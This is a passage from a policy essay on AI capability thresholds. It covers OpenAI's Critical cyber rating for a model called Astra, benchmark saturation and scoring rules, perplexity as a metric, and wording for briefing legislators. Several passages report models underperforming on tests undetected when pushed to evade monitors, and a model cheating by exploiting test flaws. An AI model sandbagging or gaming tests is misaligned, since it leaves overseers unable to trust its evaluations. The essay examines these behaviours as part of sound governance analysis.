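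A simplified calculation shows how this could work. If n groups attempt a biological attack each year, each succeeds with probability p without the model and q with it, and a success kills d people, then

added expected deaths per year = n × (q − p) × d.

Suppose that 20 groups try, a successful attack kills 10,000 people, and society will accept at most 100 added deaths a year. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than

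100 / (20 × 10,000) = 0.0005,

or 0.05 percentage points. If only two groups try, the limit is ten times as high. No test of the model can reveal how many groups there are, which is one reason why risk estimates are so uncertain.

The calculation is still useful because it puts different dangers in the same unit. Without it, a company may accept far more expected harm at its High level for cyberattacks than at its High level for biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues also found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was, which can make a threshold too strict. But a company that has to keep its risk estimate below a limit has a reason to make the estimate low.

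The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, mostly agrees. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes capability thresholds as an effective compromise and the most common choice so far. It also describes outcome-based thresholds, citing Meta. A company using them lists the outcomes it considers intolerable, then tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" a scenario that leads to one. If "uniquely" means that no other tool offers the same help, a model may stop meeting the threshold when a rival catches up. OpenAI's 2021 baseline prevents this.

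The labels in company documents don't always follow these distinctions. Koessler and colleagues point out that in 2023 OpenAI called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds". Conversely, Google DeepMind's level is nominally about capability, but it refers to "expected harm", which depends on likelihood and severity, so a test of the model alone can't settle whether the level applies.

### How Astra came to be Critical

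On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company tightened security around Astra, began monitoring all agentic use of the model for risky actions, and paused internal work on it that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred only to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

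OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) assigned the level on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement. Part of the evidence was Astra's score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. This score could not establish the Critical level on its own, because the definition concerns unknown flaws. OpenAI also suspected that the model might have seen some of the test material in training (contamination). It therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

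Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

This is good evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. It is less direct evidence about "many" critical systems, since the announcement's examples are one browser, one operating system and V8. The framework allows OpenAI to generalize from these examples, because the decision rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence as well as on test scores. An internal group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI therefore both writes the threshold and judges its own models against it, much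 as the NSA both sets and applies the threshold under the June order.

Later independent tests support OpenAI's distinction between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had rated High. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran both models in a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra broke in on all 11 runs it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

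OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but no new version appears to be public. OpenAI therefore seems to have assigned the level under rules it had already decided to replace.

### Reached, not reached, cannot be ruled out

OpenAI's two announcements reported different findings. Suppose the test results are compatible with any capability between a low estimate L and a high estimate U, and the threshold is T. Then:

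- if L ≥ T, the model has reached the threshold;
- if U < T, it has not;
- if L < T ≤ U, the developer can't rule it out.

The third finding describes what the developer knows, so better tests can change it to either of the other two even if the model stays the same. News reports often miss this distinction. A day after the first announcement, Park (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Pauses Astra at ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that tests had found Astra "crossed into" the Critical level. OpenAI reached that conclusion later, but had not done so on 7 August.

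The difference affects what a company has to do. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. The framework doesn't list "cannot rule out" as a separate finding with its own requirements. The nearest option is a recommendation for deeper research, although OpenAI also says it will start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. In August, OpenAI paused some work on Astra and continued the rest.

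"Not reached" is usually the hardest finding to support. One successful attack is enough to show that a model has the capability, but repeated failures don't rule it out. If a model fails in all of 30 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who tries 50 times has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Better prompts or tools may also reveal abilities that the testers missed, which is why OpenAI treats a test result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

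A model might also do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model can underperform in tests without being detected, at least when researchers push it to evade their monitors. OpenAI hasn't reported that Astra does this of its own accord. If a model does hold back, OpenAI's framework recommends using a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored.

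A law based on capability thresholds therefore has to specify what happens while it is unclear whether a model has reached one. If duties begin only when a developer finds that its model has reached the threshold, the developer benefits from testing less thoroughly. Starting the duties as soon as the developer can't rule this out gives it a reason to test properly, because good evidence that the model falls below the threshold can remove them. Security against theft could be required at this earlier point, while more burdensome restrictions on release could wait for a firmer finding.

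### Several models at the top level

Critical is the highest level on OpenAI's scale, so it has no upper limit. GPT-6 Astra reached it in September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, places GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at the same level. A future model that could break into any computer in the world within minutes would also be Critical.

The three models share a cyber label but already differ in ways it doesn't show. In AISI's test, the median cost of a successful run was $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with the earlier Astra. The card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also rates GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High. High in this area means a model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.

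The main drawback of a shared top level is that progress beyond it doesn't automatically trigger anything. Safeguards that were adequate for GPT-6 Astra may be too weak for a much stronger successor, even though the successor crosses no new threshold. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by requiring the company to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient for each covered release. But it also lets OpenAI reuse an earlier safeguards report if that report already addresses the risks, so someone has to notice when a new model is different enough to need a fresh assessment.

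A company could add a third level, above Critical, but would have to define it by an ability that no model has yet shown. It could also publish a score beside the label, ideally on an open-ended scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The score would show how far apart two Critical models are in general ability, though not how much more damage one could do than the other.

### When models reach the top of a test

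A capability definition with no ceiling still depends on tests, and most tests have a ceiling. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated after Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before.

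The two scores come from different problem sets. Tier 4 had 50 problems at launch and 43 after a revision in June 2026, which corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of Tier 4 problems had errors and every error made a correct answer count as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 58 per cent on the old set. A score of 5 per cent would then have meant solving about 9 per cent of the error-free problems. The errors therefore can't explain most of the rise, but they show that a test can have a ceiling well below 100 per cent without anyone knowing.

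Saturation affects fixed and moving thresholds differently. A fixed threshold of 50 per cent, set by a regulator in July 2025, would still separate the models above it from those below, although the test could not rank the models above it. A moving threshold such as "within five points of the best model" would stop rising at about 95 per cent, as the EU's could, and every later model that scored above that would qualify, however far behind the best model it was in capability.

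AISI's Zero Energy test lasted an even shorter time. The institute spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The older Astra had succeeded in 11 out of 11, so these results don't show which model is better. Twelve successes in a row also don't prove that a model always succeeds, since one with a true success rate of 78 per cent would achieve this about one time in 20.

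The two models still differed in cost per run when their success rates no longer distinguished them. A threshold could use this cost, for example by covering any model that can break into such a network for less than $1,000. But the cost depends partly on what the developer charges, so a price cut could make the threshold apply to a model that hasn't changed. A threshold based on hours or tokens per run would be less open to this problem. Engadget reports that AISI regards its results as the models' minimum capabilities.

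#### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses a measure that seems to avoid a maximum score. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks and then works out a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Put simply, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

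P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where h is the time horizon and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 per cent. Nothing in the definition limits h.

The tasks, however, do have a ceiling. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people more than 16 hours, and METR calls time horizons above that length unreliable. Suppose k = 1 and an analyst relies on five tasks of about 16 hours each. The formula gives a horizon of 24 hours if the model completes three of them and 64 hours if it completes four. METR uses all its results, not just five, but the example shows how much one long task can matter when there are so few.

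A threshold of eight hours would still be usable with these tasks. A threshold of 100 hours would need many more long tasks, which are expensive because METR has to find out how long they take people. A regulator who wanted to use a threshold that high would have to pay for the tasks before models reached it.

### When the test conditions decide the score

A second problem is that a model's result can depend on how the test is scored. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Counting those attempts as failures presumably gives the lowest figure, and counting them as successes the highest. With a threshold of 40 hours, the model would qualify under only two of the three scoring rules.

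Whether a trick should count depends on the purpose of the test. It doesn't count if the purpose is to find out whether a model can do a long programming task, but it may be the most important result if the purpose is to find out whether the model can get past security controls. A threshold therefore needs a scoring rule that fits its purpose, and someone has to choose the rule before seeing which models it affects.

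On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that presents each puzzle to the model and carries out its moves. The lower score came from a standard harness that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score came from a setup with features that OpenAI had designed to manage what information the model has available as it works.

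A regulator comparing models should probably test them all with the standard harness, the software around the model. Otherwise, a company could raise its ranking by improving that software without changing the model. Assessing how dangerous a model could be requires the better software, because an attacker would use it too. OpenAI's framework calls for the best tools available at the time for this reason. A law with both a moving threshold and a capability threshold might therefore need scores from the standard harness and from the better software.

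Conditions can also make a test too easy. Because of a setup error, both Astra models began the Zero Energy test further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login details. The result shows what they can do after a first break-in, but not whether they could have broken in themselves. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version of the test. AISI also ran the models without the safeguards in their public versions, which is appropriate for measuring capability but overstates what an ordinary user could get them to do.

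### Perplexity as an alternative

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks benchmarks were largely saturated by the time GPT-4 arrived, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Partly for this reason, he argues for using perplexity. OpenAI tracks its logarithm on a fixed sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (lower is better), according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI saw "transformative" abilities in cyber security and mathematics emerge below 0.8.

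The scale may distinguish future models, but it missed much of the progress of the past three years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress over that time came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. A threshold of 0.85 would have put both models on the same side, however much better GPT-5.2 was at actual work.

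Companies' scores are hard to compare partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total error of 900 units. If one divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their scores, measured as error per token, are 0.90 and 1.00. A shared standard could divide the error by the number of characters instead, but all the companies would still need to test on the same text and make sure that no model had been trained on it.

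Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at perplexities between 0.68 and 0.7. He says that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Developers could use a perplexity threshold in that range, as they use compute thresholds, to decide when to stop and look for new abilities, though it wouldn't show them which abilities to look for. Unlike a fixed compute threshold, it would reflect improvements in algorithms.

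## Explaining these terms to policymakers

Most legislators learn about these models from a phrase in a briefing, and will never look up a perplexity score or calculate the compute used in a training run. The phrase influences what they think a bill covers before they see the definition.

Oliver Guest compares the usual phrases in *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* (2023), an Effective Altruism Forum post for people who brief non-specialists about AI. He suggests that "highly capable foundation model" may mean much the same as "frontier AI" and be easier for policymakers to understand, for example because foundation models featured in the EU's AI Act. One expert who commented on his draft said that policy audiences were learning the term "foundation model" from the European Parliament's amendments to the Act, and that Microsoft had used "highly capable foundation model"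 in its May 2023 white paper.

That was a good reason in 2023, but it soon stopped applying in Europe. The adopted Act refers to "general-purpose AI models", so an official who learned the law from its final text may never have needed the term "foundation model". Guest also mentions "highly capable general-purpose AI", which now suits a European audience better.

Laws in California, New York and Illinois have made "foundation model" more familiar to US policymakers, since all three define a frontier model as a kind of foundation model. But they have made "frontier model" familiar too, so familiarity no longer favours either phrase. A better argument for "highly capable foundation model" is that these laws don't define it, so a speaker can explain what it means without contradicting a statute. "Frontier model" means a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in California law, but one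 of the best models of the day almost everywhere else.

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* also favours the phrase. It argues that the term is less speculative than "AGI" because policymakers already debate foundation models and some of these models exist. It also counts the lack of a presumed ceiling as an advantage, because this reminds people that the models are still improving. Neither work tested whether policymakers understand the phrase better, and both hedge their claims accordingly.

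### What each term leads a listener to assume

The table draws on the impressions of Guest and the people he consulted, with later legal uses added.

| Term | What a listener may assume | How that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | a few of the best models right now | some laws keep a model in the category after better ones appear |
| Advanced AI | something better than ordinary AI | it can mean today's best systems or future ones |
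| General-purpose AI | a versatile system, but not necessarily a strong one | the same word covers GPT-4 and anything far beyond it |
| AGI | a human-like machine that will arrive on a definite date | experts disagree about what would count |
| Superintelligence | science fiction, or something much cleverer than people | a system can be very dangerous before it gets that far |
| Highly capable foundation model | a strong version of a product that already exists | the phrase doesn't specify how strong |

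"Frontier" causes the most confusion because its ordinary and legal meanings now differ. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) tells lawmakers that frontier models are the most advanced at a given time, and counts seven of them in May 2026. Sexton then explains that laws usually define the frontier by training compute, and cites a projection that 239 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030. A lawmaker who remembers only the first definition will expect the state laws to cover about seven models in 2030.

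"Advanced AI" is Guest's default because it is plain and neutral, though he warns that speakers must define it. The people he consulted use it differently. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, uses it for systems significantly more sophisticated than existing ones, while another contributor uses it for the best systems that exist. A footnote to Guest's post suggests asking what percentage of systems count as advanced now, and what percentage will in a few years. The question is useful for any qualifier. If "advanced" means the top 2 per cent, it covers 20 models out of 1,000 and 60 out of 3,000, whereas if it means a fixed level of ability, it might eventually cover all 3,000.

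"Powerful AI" has the same problem. Guest thinks it may also sound more exciting or more frightening than "advanced AI", and so could encourage governments to race, to take precautions, or both.

"AGI" seems more precise than it is. Garfinkel mostly avoids the term because it sounds distinct and specific, but he doesn't really know what it means. A comment under the post quotes Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, who regretted the company's emphasis on the term. He pointed out that GPT-3 was general, but people were reluctant to call it AGI because they also wanted human-level competence, which the name doesn't mention.

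The term "AGI" may still be useful with legislators. Several companies have said that they want to build it. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* argues that adopting their word lets the public debate whether it shares that goal, even if the companies are wrong about what they can achieve. It also warns that talk of AGI can make its arrival seem inevitable, and that people may keep changing the definition so that "real AGI" is always just ahead. The term is therefore better suited to a hearing on what companies are trying to build than to a bill on models already in use.

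The word "superintelligence" is now familiar, though Guest expected it to sound weird to many people. By the end of 2026, Congress had a bill to ban superintelligence, and the White House had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general. A listener in Washington could reasonably ask which of these meanings the speaker intends. Some critics also object to the attention superintelligence gets. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say they take long-term risks seriously but think extreme positions about superintelligence undermine effective governance.

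### Objections to the word "frontier"

In *The harms of terminology* (2024), Gina Helfrich calls for people to reject the term "frontier AI". Schuett acknowledges her criticism but keeps the term, as most policy writers have.

A common complaint about "frontier" concerns the metaphor's history. *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) argues that Americans have used the idea of a frontier, with its land grabs and gold rushes, to justify imperialism and exploitation, and that the idea could serve the same purpose for AI. Nerlich (2023) cites the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines the adjective as being at the cutting edge of research or technology, and traces this favourable sense to the same American mythology.

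The word "frontier" can appeal to some audiences and put off others. One person told Guest that it made them think of colonialism. But he also cites signs that it is well received in Washington, such as President Kennedy's "New Frontier" and a more recent bill called the Endless Frontier Act. He adds that people who use the word might seem sympathetic to industry, because the leading developers chose it for their Frontier Model Forum.

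These objections are about tone, and replacing the word "frontier" doesn't change which models a law covers. A legislature that renamed its frontier models "highly capable foundation models" would still have the same 10^26 threshold with the same loopholes. "Highly capable" isn't neutral either, because it sounds like praise. A developer may be happy to advertise a label that lawmakers meant as a reason for caution.

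### Does a threshold imply a tipping point?

Garfinkel also raises a more serious objection, which applies to any term that suggests a threshold. In his comment on Guest's post, he is wary of language that implies "a discrete and identifiable threshold" at which AI becomes a catastrophic risk, and he gives AGI as an example. He prefers to speak of risks from "increasingly advanced AI systems", which suggests that the danger grows gradually.

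A legal threshold doesn't have to mark the point where risk begins. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, though smaller ones can also involve money laundering. The government needs a rule that bank clerks can follow, and this one limits reports to transactions that seem worth the trouble of reporting.

A simple model shows how a sharp line can come from a gradual risk. Let H(c) be the harm a regulator expects from a model with capability c, in dollars per year, and suppose that it rises smoothly with c. Testing costs K dollars per year and prevents a fraction r of the harm. The regulator should then require tests when

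r × H(c) ≥ K.

If testing prevents a tenth of the expected harm and costs $3 million, the threshold for requiring it falls where the expected harm is $30 million. If the cost of testing drops to $1 million, the threshold drops to $10 million without any change in the models. The threshold depends on the cost of testing as well as the danger, so it can't mark a natural boundary between safe and catastrophic models.

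The model is simplified, because a particular ability can appear quite suddenly. If an AI system goes from never breaking into a well-defended network to doing it regularly, a threshold set at that ability marks a real change. But network intrusion is one danger among several, and the others may appear earlier, later or more gradually, so Garfinkel's warning against assuming a single point at which AI becomes catastrophic still holds.

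The names that lawmakers and companies give to models above a threshold can mislead policymakers. The EU's stricter class is called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", so a listener will naturally conclude that the models in it pose such a risk and that other models don't. But a model can be in the class because of a presumption based on the compute used to train it. "Highly capable" is better in this respect because it describes what the model can do without implying that it is dangerous. The speaker can then explain that the threshold determines which models developers must test, and that the tests help to show which of them are dangerous.

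### What studies of understanding can show

Critics have long suspected that AI vocabulary misleads officials. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) argued that calling ordinary machine learning "AI" in policy brings to mind superhuman systems instead of narrow, fallible algorithms. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) prefers "automated systems" as the general term because it considers "AI" a marketing word.

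Some evidence supports this suspicion. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) compared two surveys of AI researchers with 40 English-language policy documents published between 2017 and 2019. It divided definitions of AI into those that compare a system with human thought or behaviour and those that describe how well a system reasons or achieves a goal.

In the first survey, of 98 researchers, 18 wrote their own definition, and 72 per cent of these were of the second kind. With so few definitions, the true share could be anywhere from about half to nearly nine tenths, even if the 18 were a random sample. The second survey, a better test, asked 86 researchers to choose among four ready-made definitions, and 65 per cent chose one that described reasoning or goals. In the policy documents, 57 per cent of the definitions emphasised a comparison with people.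 The word "human" also appeared more often in the documents' definitions (62 per cent) than in the researchers' (28 per cent). Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

Krafft and colleagues conclude that policymakers may worry too much about future human-like machines and overlook systems already in use. This conclusion goes further than their data. They studied documents rather than policymakers, and some of the documents came from companies and campaign groups. People who read a definition that mentions humans also do not necessarily imagine a robot. The data predate ChatGPT, which gave many officials their first direct experience of a foundation model.

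Earlier work that the paper cites comes closer to showing a practical effect. City employees did not regard automated licence plate readers as AI, while 80 per cent of the researchers in the first survey did. An official who shared the employees' view could easily fail to apply an AI law to the readers. In a British survey, about a quarter of the people who described AI (155 of 622) described it as robots.

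*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that when developers use human terms for AI systems, people predictably attribute understanding and agency to those systems, even if the developers say they don't mean that. This is a reason to explain "highly capable" through tasks, such as writing software or finding security flaws, and to avoid phrases such as "as clever as a graduate". "Capable" is less likely than "intelligent" to have this effect, since people also describe machines as capable.

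Research on how people read probability words offers a useful comparison. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 per cent. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public in 24 countries how they understood such phrases. People gave figures closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought their answers closer to the official meaning and helped them tell the phrases apart.

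"Highly capable" is also a vague phrase that experts use with a definite meaning in mind, so by analogy it seems sensible to put a number next to it. But most people have some sense of what 90 per cent means, while very few have any sense of 10^26 FLOP. Guest also warns in footnotes that definitions in FLOP may be harder for non-technical audiences. Naming a model that meets the definition and one that doesn't would probably help more than the number alone.

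More direct evidence comes from two experiments that Markus Langer and colleagues published in 2022. Members of the public read about decision-making software under different names, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The name affected how complex they thought the software was and how much they trusted it. The participants weren't legislators, and the experiments didn't include terms with a threshold, such as "highly capable foundation model".

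Testing those terms would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give two groups of legislative staff a short briefing with the same definition, using "frontier model" for one group and "highly capable foundation model" for the other. They could then ask whether the term still applies to a model after a rival overtakes it, whether it would apply to a model far stronger than any existing one, and whether a model below the threshold is safe. By the usual standards of statistical power, the study would need about 150 people per group to detect a difference between 60 and 75 per cent in correct answers to one question. The results would show which misunderstanding each term causes, which would help someone writing a briefing more than a general verdict on which term is better.

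### Analogies for compute and capability

Sexton explains compute to lawmakers by comparing it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The comparison presents compute as an amount of work, which helps listeners distinguish it from the speed of a chip. It also helps explain why compute is only a proxy. A clerk can move the beads many times and still get the wrong answer, and a clerk with a better method needs fewer moves.

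The abacus comparison does little to convey the scale. If all eight billion people on Earth moved one bead every second, they would need about 400 million years to make 10^26 moves and 40 million years to make 10^25. The two thresholds in the American dispute are therefore far apart, though both are too large to imagine. The comparison also doesn't explain what the calculations are for. Someone might picture the model working out one enormous sum, when training actually consists of a vast number of small corrections to its parameters.

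A comparison with vehicles is more helpful for explaining capability. Steinbrueck's *Talking about 'AI'* borrows one from the book *AI Snake Oil*, in which the word "AI" is as vague as "vehicle" would be if people had no other word for bicycles and aircraft. In Steinbrueck's version, bicycles are small models that do one task on a local device, and aircraft are foundation models with hundreds of billions of parameters. This quickly shows why one set of rules for all AI makes little sense. But it doesn't help explain "highly capable", which separates stronger foundation models from weaker ones, because the comparison treats them all as aircraft.

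A general-purpose model is also like a jet engine in that one developer trains it and thousands of companies build it into their products. One company builds the engine, others fit it to passenger jets or cargo planes, and safety authorities can check it before anyone knows every route it will fly. But engineers design an engine to produce a certain thrust, and it won't unexpectedly gain other abilities. Developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, and users may discover more later. An engine also has a maximum thrust, so policymakers may wrongly infer from the analogy that "highly capable" has a ceiling.

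The closest comparison for the whole phrase may be "large aircraft", which US aviation rules define as any aircraft with a maximum take-off weight above 12,500 pounds, or about 5.7 tonnes. There is no upper limit, so even the biggest airliner is a large aircraft. The rule doesn't imply that flying becomes dangerous at 12,500 pounds, or that a lighter plane can't crash. Weight is a proxy, like compute, and regulators care about it mostly because it indicates other things about the aircraft and the harm it could do. The main difference is that models trained with a given amount of compute become dramatically more capable every year, while aircraft of a given weight don't. Anyone who uses the analogy should mention this difference, because it is why an AI threshold needs regular review and the aircraft one mostly doesn't.

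An example from arms control can make the same point about proxies to a legislator who distrusts analogies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit. According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the Soviet Union then developed a system that could position such weapons in space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. The weapons would come down before completing an orbit. Similarly, a law that covers models based on their training compute can miss an equally capable model distilled from a larger one.

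### An explanation for a legislator

A spoken explanation has to leave most of this out. Here is a version of about 120 words for a member of the California legislature:

> A foundation model is an AI model that people can adapt to many tasks. "Highly capable" means the powerful ones, which may need extra checks. California uses the term "frontier model" for any that took more than 100 trillion trillion calculations to train. The first was xAI's Grok 3, in 2025. Crossing this threshold doesn't make a model dangerous or human-like, and a model below it isn't necessarily safe. There is no upper limit, because a stronger model needs the checks at least as much. The threshold will go out of date as developers learn to do more with less computing. The Department of Technology must advise you every year on whether to change it, but only the legislature can make the change.

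"100 trillion trillion" is 10^26 in words. It will still mean little to most listeners, so the next sentence gives a model as an example. Grok 3 is a safer example than Claude because Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than that amount.

A speaker in a hurry is most likely to cut the sentence about safety below the threshold, but it is probably the most important one. Without it, a legislator could vote for the bill believing that it covers every dangerous model.

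Policymakers in other jurisdictions need different facts. In Brussels, the speaker should use the term "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", give the EU's lower threshold of 10 trillion trillion calculations, and name the European Commission as the body that can change that threshold.

If a member of Congress asks about the federal order of June 2026, the speaker can say that the director of the NSA sets the threshold, but can't say what the threshold is.
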